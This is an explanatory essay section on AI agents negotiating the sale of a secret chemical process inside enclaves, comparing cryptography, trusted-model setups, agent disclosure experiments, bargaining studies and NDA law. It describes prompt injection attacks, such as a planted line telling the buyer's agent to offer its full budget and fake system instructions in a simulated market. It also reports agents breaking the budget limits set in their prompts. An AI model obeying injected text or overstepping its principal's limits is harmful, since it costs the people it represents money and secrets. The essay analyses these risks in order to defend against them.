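Cryptography can be fast on narrow questions. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict how a secret drug interacts with a known biological target. Two-party computation took under 10 milliseconds per prediction on average, and the results matched the unprotected model to within 0.02%. The developers achieved this by designing the model to do little computation on the secret input. Their system relies on a trusted dealer, someone who gives both sides matching random numbers beforehand, and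 doesn't yet protect against active cheating. Progress is slower with larger models that only analyze text. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports about 26% less waiting time on BERT-large than the best earlier system of its kind, and someone has to prepare new keys in advance for every run.

### An enclave made of mathematics

Indistinguishability obfuscation would come closest to replacing the enclave. It scrambles a program to hide how the program works without changing what it does. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. The chemist could put her notes and her agent into such a program and send it to the manufacturer. He would run it with his own agent's instructions and get a price or a refusal, and neither of them would have to trust a host or chip maker.

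In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such a scheme from assumptions that many cryptographers find plausible. Their result removed much of the doubt about whether one can exist, but known constructions are far too slow for practical programs, let alone for two language models talking to each other. Stephenson and colleagues consider the technique largely theoretical.

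Even a fast version could be rerun, because the scrambled program is an ordinary file that can't record that it has already run. The manufacturer could make a thousand copies and try a different budget in each until he found the lowest price the chemist's agent would accept. Doing the same with an enclave would require rolling it back, which takes some effort.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest combining obfuscation with a blockchain, which can supply the memory that obfuscation lacks. The program could refuse to run without proof that the public record contains one entry for this session, with a fingerprint of the manufacturer's instructions. If the program also derived its random choices from that entry, running it again would give the same answer. This scheme would still not delete anything. The manufacturer would keep the file containing her process, and she would depend on the obfuscation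 remaining unbroken for as long as the process had value.

### A model as the trusted third party

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) observe that people need these protocols because they have no third party they all trust. They propose using a capable language model as that third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. The model then reads everyone's data in plain text, answers, and retains nothing.

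In one of their examples, several research groups submit lists of their current projects, and the model tells them only whether any of them are competing. This is close to the manufacturer's worry that his laboratory has already tried the chemist's idea. Writing this check as a cryptographic circuit would be very hard, because two groups may describe the same project in entirely different words. For the model, it is an ordinary reading task that takes a single run.

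Relying on a trusted model gives a weaker guarantee than cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues call the guarantee heuristic because nobody can prove that a model will understand the question correctly. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with a definite answer, which was to check whether a coloring of a network gives neighboring points different colors. The model was right only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the check more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, so its score is little guide to how current models would do, but the result supports keeping the budget check in ordinary code.

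Most of the proposal's assumptions are the same as an enclave's: isolation, a way to verify what is running, deletion after the session and an output rule. Shumailov and colleagues expect side channels to be a problem here too, and the practical version they describe runs in enclaves. In the long run, a simpler machine might be enough, because it would need to run only one fixed model. They imagine a chip with the model built in, which the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints, then operate inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. But the parties also have to trust the model's judgment, which an enclave running ordinary code doesn't require. An NDAI zone already relies on both the enclave and the model's judgment.

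Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version of this inside enclaves. They found that a model in an enclave can still reveal private inputs in its answers, so they trained the model to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report negligible leakage in their tests, but leave side-channel attacks on the hardware out of scope.

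### What the two sides can combine today

The chemist can already use cryptography for many of the steps around the conversation. She could begin by proving a certified yield, if she is willing to reveal that such a yield is possible. The manufacturer then decides the most he would pay for a process with that yield, and a two-party computation checks whether his limit is above her minimum, which takes little computing power. If the limits don't overlap, the talks end, and he has learned that her minimum is at least as high as his limit but nothing about the catalyst.

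Next, they could run a few small tests on her encrypted data, for example to predict whether a by-product is toxic. A law firm could act as the dealer, since the dealer never has to see either side's data. For a secret as valuable as hers, they should use a protocol that also resists active cheating, even if it takes minutes instead of milliseconds.

Only the open-ended part, where the agents read the notebook and argue about its value, still needs an enclave. The key to the chemist's notes can stay split among several parties until then, and a contingent payment can handle the exchange afterwards. The chemist would risk a break-in to the enclave only with buyers who had passed the earlier checks.

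## Do AI agents bargain and disclose as the scheme needs?

The part of the sale that still needs an enclave is also the part that depends on the agents' judgment. The chemist's agent has to explain her process, the manufacturer's agent has to work out what it is worth to him, and they have to agree on a price near $6 million without either principal watching. Theorem 1 assumes that they do this perfectly. Later in the same paper, Stephenson and colleagues drop this assumption and calculate how badly the manufacturer's agent can misjudge prices before the manufacturer would do better not to take part.

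### How large an error the theory tolerates

The buyer's agent still tries to offer θω, the price under the Nash rule, but it misses by a random amount, with all errors between −E and E equally likely. The damage is limited because the seller's agent refuses every offer below θω and a budget cap stops the buyer's agent from paying more than θ, the right price for the most valuable invention in the model. For the chemist, θ is 0.6, so if 1 again stands for $20 million, the cap is $12 million.

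Without a cap, half of the agent's offers are too low, so the seller's agent refuses them and the buyer gains nothing. The other half succeed but exceed the right price by E/2 on average. An average invention is worth 0.5, and buying it at the right price would gain him (1 − θ)/2. His average gain per session is therefore

½ × [(1 − θ)/2 − E/2] = (1 − θ − E)/4

When θ is 0.6, this falls to zero at E = 0.4, or $8 million. The cap prevents the worst overpayments, which adds E²/(12θ) to his average gain as long as E is no larger than θ. With the cap, he breaks even at E = 0.6, or $12 million. On these figures, an agent that is often wrong by several million dollars could still be worth sending.

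The largest errors that Stephenson and colleagues analyze in detail have E = 2θ, which is $24 million in the chemist's case. With the cap, the buyer's average gain is then

(6 − 11θ)/24

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11. At θ = 0.6, the manufacturer loses an average of 0.025, or $500,000, per session. Because θ = (1 + α₀)/2, he gains only if sellers could earn less than about 9% of an invention's value on their own (α₀ < 1/11), and the chemist could earn 20%. Stephenson and colleagues write that the cap lets a buyer tolerate errors slightly larger than the value of the best invention, but their figure of about 1.09 applies only when θ is exactly 6/11. They call the arrangement robust to imperfect agents, which holds for moderate errors but not for the largest errors they analyze.

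In this model, small errors greatly reduce the manufacturer's gain. Suppose its agent aims to offer $6 million and is never wrong by more than $500,000. Half of its offers fall short, and the chemist's agent rejects them, even $5.9 million for a process that would earn the chemist only $2 million on her own. Half of the sessions therefore end in deletion, which perfect agents never needed, and the manufacturer's average gain drops from $4 million to less than $2 million.

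The manufacturer can fix this by aiming $500,000 higher. The chemist's agent then accepts every offer, and his average gain is $3.5 million. Stephenson and colleagues consider such a buffer only for the largest errors, where a small buffer helps the buyer if θ is below 1/2. Under the Nash rule θ is never below 1/2, so a buffer helps with small errors but not with the largest ones. The chemist could instead tell her agent to accept slightly less than $6 million, but a manufacturer who knew this would offer slightly less.

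The calculation also assumes that errors are random and average out to zero. A principal who knew that his agent always overpaid by a tenth could tell it to bid lower. But the other side has an incentive to push the errors in its own favor, and errors caused on purpose don't average out.

The only mistake the seller's agent can make in the model is to disclose too little. Stephenson and colleagues think this doesn't undermine the seller's decision to use the enclave, because she still gets paid for whatever her agent reveals. But if the chemist's agent revealed only half of the process, she would end up with $4 million instead of $6 million, even if she could sell that half by itself.

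### Do agents disclose when it is safe?

Bottazzi and Park tested whether language models disclose an invention when they have reason to think doing so is safe. They gave ten models the role of the seller's agent, with ten different inventions to sell. Each model's prompt summarized the argument for NDAI zones and instructed the agent to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details, and the researchers recorded a single reply.

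They varied what the agent knew about its surroundings:

1. The prompt states that there is no enclave and that messages may leak.
2. The prompt states that the agent is in an enclave that will erase the messages if there is no deal.
3. The prompt makes the same claim, and the agent must also call a tool that checks the attestation. The tool reports success.
4. The prompt is identical to the previous one, but the tool reports failure.

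Each combination was run five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared every reply with a list of the invention's confidential details and scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
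| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| **All ten** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

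On average, an unsupported sentence in the prompt raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 to that. A failed attestation pushed disclosure well below the level the models chose when the prompt told them there was no enclave at all. (The paper gives the effect of failure as a drop of 0.354 from the passing case. That is the drop from the case with only a claim. From the passing case it is 0.377.)

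A passing attestation had a small average effect because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Two of the older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for most of the decline, and each disclosed nothing in at least half of the runs with a passing attestation. Among the other eight models, average disclosure rose from 0.39 to 0.54. The weak overall result may therefore reflect the behavior of older models more than the effect of attestation, although Kimi K2.5 also disclosed less and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed.

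To compare models, Bottazzi and Park calculate how much of a model's response is due to the attestation. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are its average scores in the first three conditions, the index is

(d₃ − d₂) / (|d₂ − d₁| + |d₃ − d₂|)

A score of 1 means that only the attestation made a difference, 0 means that only the claim did, and a negative score means that a passing attestation reduced disclosure. Scores ranged from −0.81 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for Grok 3. An agent with a high score can still disclose too little to be useful. Grok 3 revealed little more than a quarter of the details when the attestation passed.

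For the chemist, the most worrying figure is probably GPT-5.2's disclosure of 0.437 after a failed attestation. GPT-5.2 halved its disclosure when the environment failed this security check, but it still revealed over two-fifths of the invention to its counterpart. The model by Stephenson and colleagues does not account for this mistake, because it assumes that nothing disclosed to the agents can leak.

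Bottazzi and Park take what the agents wrote as a sign of whether the agents believed the environment was safe. But an agent that believes it is safe may still hold back details in its first reply because it expects a second round, and the experiment stopped after one. Claude Opus 4.6's low scores could reflect caution about the enclave or a habit of revealing things in stages, as biotechnology firms do. The judge was one of the ten models tested, which could have affected the scores, though its list of specific details left less room for favoritism than a general impression would have.

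Bottazzi and Park only simulated the enclave, so every claim of safety in the experiment was false, and the models that distrusted these claims were right. This matters less for comparing how models respond to the same text, but it makes a cautious model hard to fault, because an agent cannot tell a genuine tool result from a made-up one. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models.

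### Letting ordinary code do the checking

Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety, and they call closing this gap "the central open challenge" for such agents. The chemist's agent doesn't have to verify safety, because her software checks the attestation before it sends her notes. If the check fails, the agent never receives the process and can't reveal it, however easily it is fooled. Hazy Research's prototype also leaves the check to the protocol rather than the language model.

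This addresses half of the problem well. Ordinary code compares two fingerprints the same way every time, while the ten models reacted to the same report in widely different ways. Neither the code nor an agent can detect that an attacker has signed a report with a stolen key.

Having code do the checking doesn't make the agent disclose. The agent then has only the information in its prompt, as in the second condition, where the models revealed less than half of the details on average. The chemist could replace the instruction to balance disclosure against risk with an order to reveal everything. This might work well, but Bottazzi and Park didn't test it.

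She could also decide what to disclose herself instead of leaving it to her agent. In the theory, she does best by disclosing everything the hardware can protect, so the program can copy her notes straight to the manufacturer's agent, and her own agent only has to answer questions and bargain. If she wants to keep part of the process secret, she can leave it out of the file before the session. Her agent then can't spoil the sale by withholding too much, though it can still explain the process badly.

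A model that discloses whenever its prompt mentions an enclave is dangerous outside one, because anyone can write such a prompt. GPT-5.2 revealed 89% of the details based only on the claim that it was in an enclave. The chemist should therefore never give the process to the agent that answers her email, even if it runs on the same model as the agent in the enclave.

Agents may also accept confidentiality and then fail to use it. Bottazzi and Park came to their question through a trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. Players negotiate, then all move at once, and their secrets are the moves they plan. In the version with NDAI zones, two players could discuss a pact knowing that nothing would leave the zone unless they agreed on one.

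The language models formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary negotiation, although the researchers had expected more and stronger ones. The models also exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the agents didn't realize they were protected, but they give no figures for the trial. Another possible explanation is that conversations in Diplomacy can build trust for the next round even when they don't end in a pact, and players lose that benefit if the zone deletes them. A one-time sale of a chemical process depends less on building trust for later rounds, so the result may not apply there.

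Their other trial was an app that matched people by compatibility and revealed their private profiles only if they were a good match. It produced no usable measure because the profiles differed too much in structure and sensitivity for the researchers to define a correct result. Disclosure of an invention is easier to score because a judge can check it against a list of technical details.

### When one agent bargains better than the other

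Even if both agents disclose everything they should, they still have to divide $8 million. Earlier work on agents that inspect and forget information barely addresses this problem. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues simulated a market in which buyers' agents could read information before paying and forgot whatever they didn't buy. It was an early demonstration of the idea and used language models that are now well out of date. Later experiments focused on the bargaining.

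In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. A conversation could last up to 30 rounds. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. As a seller, GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned about 12 times as much. Among models from one family with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

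The choice of model mattered more for sellers. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points depending on the buyer's model, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller's. If this holds for inventions, the chemist has more to lose from a poor agent than the manufacturer. But the comparison is loose, because her agent would be selling something whose value is in dispute, not a phone with a known retail price.

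Hard bargaining wasn't always profitable. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed few sales, which reduced its total profit. In the chemist's case, a failed deal destroys $8 million of value, so an agent that risks losing the sale by insisting on an extra $200,000 is a bad agent.

Some agents also broke their limits. Zhu and colleagues report buyers' agents that spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents that sold below the wholesale price. The limits were instructions in a prompt, and these failures are a strong reason to check the price in ordinary code. The program outlined earlier does this for the manufacturer's budget but relies on the chemist's agent to enforce her $2 million minimum. Rejecting any price below that minimum would take one more line of code.

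A cap stops only the worst mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. An agent that knows it may spend $7 million might therefore readily settle at $6.8 million. The manufacturer could give his agent a lower target, such as $5.5 million, and keep the real cap in the code.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for their owners. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then traded on the office messaging system for a week, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought an employee the same kind of snowboard he already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

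Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent, to the same buyer. There is no good reason to expect the same percentage when the item is a secret process, but if it did hold, 13% of a $6 million sale would be nearly $800,000.

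The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is exactly fair, and those with the stronger agent rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. They could see every deal when they compared the runs, whereas a principal outside an enclave will see at most one price.

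Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. A specific number in an agent's instructions may therefore affect who gets the larger share of the $8 million more than an order to be tough would. Anthropic tested its own models on volunteers from its staff, in a market where nobody had much reason to cheat, so the experiment is better evidence that unequal agents produce unequal deals than that agents are safe to use among strangers.

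Inside an enclave, the principals can run both agents on the same model and check its fingerprint, so that neither side has a stronger negotiator. But each side then knows exactly which model it will face. The manufacturer could run thousands of practice negotiations against a copy, using made-up processes, until he found the arguments that lead it to accept low offers. The chemist could practice too, but the manufacturer can probably afford more computing time.

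### Persuasion by the other side's text

An agent's language model receives both its instructions and its opponent's messages as text through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in material it is only supposed to read. For example, a dishonest seller could write on page 40 of the chemist's notebook that independent experts have confirmed the yield and that the evaluating agent should now offer its full budget.

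*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks of this kind in a simulated market run by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Agents for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, and agents for the businesses answered questions and made offers. Some businesses put manipulative text into their descriptions: invented awards, fictitious satisfied customers, scare stories about competitors or fake system instructions. One of the stronger injections claimed that rival restaurants were closed because of an E. coli outbreak or under FBI investigation.

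Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 was also largely resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash was largely resistant to all of them except the strong injection. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative business. The ordinary sales tricks also worked on the two smaller models.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the better ones resisted well. But the researchers used fixed attack texts, written in advance. A manufacturer who can rehearse against the exact model is more likely to find a text that works, and he needs it to work only once. The potential reward is also greater. A restaurant that deceives an agent sells one more meal, whereas getting the chemist's agent to accept $2.5 million instead of $6 million saves the manufacturer $3.5 million.

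Bansal and colleagues also found that, even without deception, all the models strongly preferred the first offer they received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time and third offers hardly ever, which gave a fast business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a slow one. The agents seemed to take the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. If the chemist's agent had the same habit, it might accept an opening bid of $2.1 million because that exceeds her minimum. Agents don't always do this in two-party bargaining, since those in Project Deal made counteroffers. She could still reduce the risk by forbidding her agent to accept the first bid, or by setting the minimum in the code at $4 million, though she would then lose some deals that would have suited her.

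Deletion makes manipulation safer for whoever tries it, because if an injection fails and the talks collapse, the evidence is deleted with the session. After a sale, the manufacturer can detect manipulation more easily than the chemist can. He receives the process, and if the program also gives him the exact file that his agent read, he can find the false claim on page 40 and complain. The chemist receives only the terms and the money, and whatever his agent wrote to persuade hers is deleted. Releasing the full conversation after each sale would fix this, but it would also show her how much his agent had been willing to pay.

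### Finding out why a deal failed

If the negotiation fails, the program returns only "no deal" to the chemist, whereas a human negotiator could explain what happened. Her process may be useless in the manufacturer's plant, or his agent may have misunderstood it. Her agent may have withheld the catalyst or refused a generous offer that was slightly below its target. The other side may have used a planted instruction to confuse her agent, or time may have run out. Each of these calls for a different response, but the chemist can't tell from the result which one occurred.

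Better engineering couldn't simply remove this problem, because the program deletes the transcript to protect both sides. The same problem makes it harder for Bottazzi and Park to repeat their experiment in a real enclave.

The principals can test their agents beforehand. The chemist could invent a process of similar difficulty, run the same model with the same instructions on her own computer, and read everything. If 100 rehearsals produce no serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 3%. This figure applies only to opponents like the ones she rehearsed against, and she doesn't know what instructions the manufacturer will give its agent. Public competitions could supply more inventive opponents. According to its *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, ARIA, the British agency that funded Bottazzi and Park's study, will launch an Arena with open challenges for tools that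 help agents coordinate securely, and prize funds of several million pounds.

The program can also return part of the real session to her without revealing anything about the manufacturer. If her agent has to write its description of the process before it receives any message from the other side, that text depends only on her notes, her instructions and chance. The program can encrypt the text for her, pad it to a fixed length and send it to her even if the deal fails. She would then learn whether her agent had left out the catalyst.

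The bargaining is harder to review, because everything her agent writes after the first exchange may reflect what his agent has told it. A separate model inside the enclave could read the whole conversation and report whether both agents had followed their instructions. That model might be manipulated in the same way, and its report would also carry information out of the enclave. If the chemist learned from the report that her agent had refused an offer above her minimum, she would know that the manufacturer's agent thought the process was worth more than $2 million to him.

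In the error model of Stephenson and colleagues, half of all sessions fail even though every invention is worth buying, so one good process in eight would end in "no deal" with three manufacturers in a row. After three failures, the chemist may conclude that her process is worthless and stop offering it, even though the only problem was an agent that kept refusing $5.9 million.

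## How do the guarantees compare with a non-disclosure agreement between people?

If the chemist negotiates in person, the manufacturer can tell her why he is turning her down. But he also leaves with everything he has read, and she must rely on a non-disclosure agreement to stop him from using it. Stephenson and colleagues call the enclave an "ironclad NDA". Early in their paper they expect it to substitute for such contracts, but in the conclusion they call it a supplement and suggest pairing secure hardware with better rules on liability for breaches. Which view is right depends on when the sale goes wrong.

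### What an NDA contains

An NDA starts by defining what is confidential. Common Paper's standard form covers information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, though the parties can narrow this to information that the owner has marked (*Require Confidential Information to be marked*). The chemist needs the wider version because she may mention her catalyst aloud. The New York City Bar Association's *Model Unilateral NDA* (2023) also covers the buyer's own notes, summaries and forecasts if they contain or derive from what the seller disclosed. The contract then limits what the buyer may do with this information, usually to deciding whether to buy.

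Some information stays outside the contract. The New York model and teaching material from PLI (2017), an organization that trains lawyers, exclude four kinds between them:

- information that is or becomes public, unless the buyer made it public by breaking the contract
- information the buyer already had
- information he gets from somebody else who was free to share it
- information he develops independently, without using the seller's

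These exceptions are fair because, without them, a manufacturer who had been testing the same catalyst for a year could lose the right to his own work by reading her notebook. But a dishonest manufacturer can also use them as his best defense.

Most NDAs require the buyer to return the information or destroy it. Holloway's *Example Mutual Confidentiality Agreement*, from a guide to angel investing, requires this within five days of a request, with written certification. As with any deletion receipt, the buyer can sign the certificate and still keep a copy. NDAs also expire. One posted on Hugging Face, between an association and its board members, ends after five years, though the duties continue for anything the association disclosed before then. If those duties ended too, the manufacturer might be free to use the process in the sixth year, even if it were still valuable.

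If he breaks the contract, the chemist can ask a court for damages and an injunction ordering him to stop using the process. In the US she can usually also sue him for misappropriating a trade secret. Under the federal trade-secret statute, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, this includes using a secret without consent while knowing that it came with a duty to limit its use. The statute lets a court award her losses plus any gain of his that her losses don't already cover, or a reasonable royalty instead. If he acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add as much as twice that amount, plus her lawyers' fees.

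### Why a breach often goes unpunished

The manufacturer can buy the process for $6 million, or he can use it for free and risk a lawsuit. If D is what a court would award and q is the probability that he ever has to pay it, stealing costs him more on average than buying only if q × D is above $6 million.

| Award | Amount | Probability at which stealing costs as much as buying |
|---|---|---|
| The price she lost | $6 million | 100% |
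| Her loss and the rest of his gain | $10 million | 60% |
| The same, with the maximum addition for willful and malicious conduct | $30 million | 20% |

His legal costs and damage to his reputation lower these thresholds somewhat. But q is the chance that she finds out, proves her case and collects the money, and each of these is difficult. The process runs behind factory walls, and as Stephenson and colleagues point out, she would in principle have to monitor every possible use of it. If she discovers that he is using her catalyst, he can claim that his own laboratory found it.

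Suing also costs money, and in the US each side normally pays its own lawyers. If a lawsuit costs the chemist $2 million and she has one chance in three of winning $6 million, her expected gain is zero. She also has to sue within three years of when she discovered the misuse, or should have discovered it.

In a 2010 study of trade-secret cases in US federal courts, David Almeling and colleagues found that more than 85% of the cases involved an accused person who was the owner's employee or business partner. The danger therefore seems to come mainly from people the owner trusted with the secret, as the chemist would trust the manufacturer. But the study covers only cases that reached court, and nobody can count the breaches that owners never notice.

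Some NDAs include a residuals clause, which lets the buyer use what his staff remember. Common Paper's *Mutual right to use residual information* offers one as an optional addition to a standard contract. The clause typically covers ideas that people remember unaided and didn't memorize on purpose. Companies want it because their engineers work on many projects and can't sort what they know by where they learned it. It could be disastrous for the chemist, because the name of a catalyst is easy to remember.

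Without such a clause, having memorized information doesn't excuse someone for misusing it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, states that facts an employee has memorized can still be trade secrets. By law, however, a court can't forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions it places on the employment must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

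A residuals clause makes even less sense for software, which can retain everything disclosed to it word for word. If the principals adapt an ordinary NDA for use with agents, they should remove the clause or limit it to people.

### Why many investors refuse to sign

Venture investors commonly refuse to sign an NDA before hearing a pitch. An investor who hears 500 pitches a year and signs a five-year NDA for each would have 2,500 in force after five years. Many of the pitches resemble each other, so a founder he rejects may accuse him of sharing an idea with whichever company he funds. Stephenson and colleagues compare the risk of signing to the risk of overpaying, because the investor accepts a possible liability for information that may be worth very little. Holloway's sample contract addresses this risk by having the founder acknowledge that the investor may already be developing something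 similar or hearing about it from others.

An enclave appeals to an investor for the same reason. If his agent turns down a pitch and the program deletes it, he never sees the idea, and he can show that the agreed program would not have given it to him. The chemist may therefore be able to pitch to people who would never have signed her NDA.

### Four cases

If the talks fail under an NDA, the manufacturer has already read the process, and the chemist must rely on his honesty and on her ability to catch him if he misuses it. With an enclave, he learns only that there was no deal and whatever he can infer from that. The enclave was designed for this case and is clearly better here, provided the hardware is secure.

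Now suppose he buys the process for $6 million, for use only in his own plants, and a year later sells it to his main rival for $3 million. The enclave can't prevent this, because it has already released the process to him and he can copy it. Only the law restrains him. The chemist can sue him for breaking the terms of the sale, and she can sue the rival if the rival knew or had reason to know that the manufacturer wasn't allowed to sell. If the agents never agreed on any limits, the manufacturer may argue that he bought the process outright and was free to resell it.

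In the third case, somebody breaks into the hardware and steals the process during the talks. The enclave provides no compensation, but the trade-secret statute applies even without a contract, because "improper means" include theft and electronic espionage. A thief can face up to ten years in prison. The statute can also apply without a break-in. If a bug delivers her notes to the manufacturer, he may not use them once he knows that they are a trade secret and reached him by mistake, unless he has already materially changed his position, perhaps by building a plant.

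But she first has to learn who took the process, and a technician may not have $10 million. The cloud company has the money, but standard terms for cloud services usually cap its liability at roughly what the customer has paid over the past year, which might be a few hundred dollars for a single session. Under a well-drafted NDA, by contrast, she could claim damages from the manufacturer if a hacker stole her notes from his poorly protected server.

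Finally, neither arrangement helps the chemist if a rival invents the same process independently. US law expressly permits independent derivation and reverse engineering, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) also treats independent discovery as lawful. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, anyone may generally analyze a product on the market, so a rival could look for traces of the chemist's catalyst in the manufacturer's goods. A patent could stop the rival, but she would have to publish her process to get one.

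The two arrangements differ if the manufacturer himself invents the catalyst independently. After talks under an NDA, he has to explain how his laboratory found a catalyst described in notes he had been given, whereas after talks in an enclave he can point out that he never received the notes. This protects an honest manufacturer from a false accusation, but it also protects one who broke into the enclave without leaving a trace, because the chemist can no longer show that he had access to her notes.

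### The comparison by kind of protection

| | NDA | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevention** | None, beyond the threat of a lawsuit | Withholds the process from a buyer who doesn't buy, if hardware and code hold |
| **Detection** | The chemist has to discover misuse herself, but can show what she handed over | A break-in may leave no trace |
| **Compensation** | Damages or a royalty, if she wins and he can pay | None |
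| **Scope** | Everything the contract defines as confidential, including use after a sale | What enters the session, until the program releases it |
| **Duration** | The agreed term, often several years | The session, though old encrypted copies stay safe only while the encryption does |
| **Jurisdiction** | Depends on which courts will hear the case and enforce the judgment | The technology works alike everywhere, but claims after a failure still need a court |
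| **Cost** | Little to sign, a great deal to enforce | Mostly the review of the program, which many users can share |
| **Who must be trusted** | The manufacturer, his staff and the courts | The chip makers, the host, the people who reviewed the code and the agents |

Jurisdiction matters more than the table shows. The US statute covers conduct abroad only if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if an act in furtherance of the offense took place in the US. It might not cover a foreign manufacturer that resold the process outside the country. Protection used to vary markedly between EU member states, until the 2016 directive introduced a common definition and common remedies. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) examines how uniform protection has become in practice.

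### What the law allows people to report

Neither a contract nor an enclave should hide a crime. Suppose the manufacturer's plant data show that he is dumping a toxic by-product. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, an individual can't be held liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a court applying this section to a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and disclosed some to her attorney.

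The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, but its text doesn't mention breach of contract, so a careful drafter writes the exception into the NDA. Employers must also include notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. An employer who leaves it out loses the right to extra damages and lawyers' fees from that person. So if the chemist agrees to help install her process at the plant, her consulting contract should contain the notice.

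In an enclave, there may be nobody to report wrongdoing. Under an NDA, the chemist or her advisers might read the plant data and notice the dumping. In the enclave, only the agents read it, the immunity applies to individuals, and the program lets nothing out. The manufacturer's own employees can still report what they see at work. The principals could allow an agent to alert the authorities, but a dishonest agent could abuse that extra output, and a false alarm would expose an innocent firm's secrets. An engineer who broke into the enclave to look for evidence would get no protection for the break-in, because the statute doesn't excuse unlawful access.

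### What the law requires companies to keep

Businesses may normally delete their records. In 2003, a US federal court explained that it can punish a party for destroying evidence only if the party had a duty to preserve it (quoted in Law360's *A Closer Look At Antitrust Agencies' Chat Platforms Guidance*, 2024). According to Proskauer's *FTC and DOJ Clarify Preservation Obligations for Instant Messaging Platforms*, this duty arises when a company anticipates or learns of an investigation or lawsuit. The company should then switch off any automatic deletion at once.

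On January 26, 2024, the US antitrust enforcers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, announced changes to their standard demands for documents to address disappearing messages. The FTC describes the duty to preserve documents as longstanding and applies it to tools that allow "immediate and irretrievable destruction" of communications. It gives Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples, but the description also fits an NDAI zone. Companies that fail to produce such messages risk court sanctions and possibly charges of obstructing justice. The Justice Department has since moved its version of the announcement to an archive of possibly outdated material, but the duty is much older than the announcement.

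Courts expect companies to make sure their staff preserve evidence. JD Supra's *FTC and DOJ Emphasize Companies' Duty* quotes a 2023 ruling in an antitrust case over Google's app store, in which the court complained that Google "did nothing in the way of auditing or monitoring Chat preservation". Under the federal rules of procedure, courts can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic evidence, such as telling the jury to assume it was unfavorable, only if a party intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that moved its talks into an enclave after hearing of an investigation would have trouble denying that intent.

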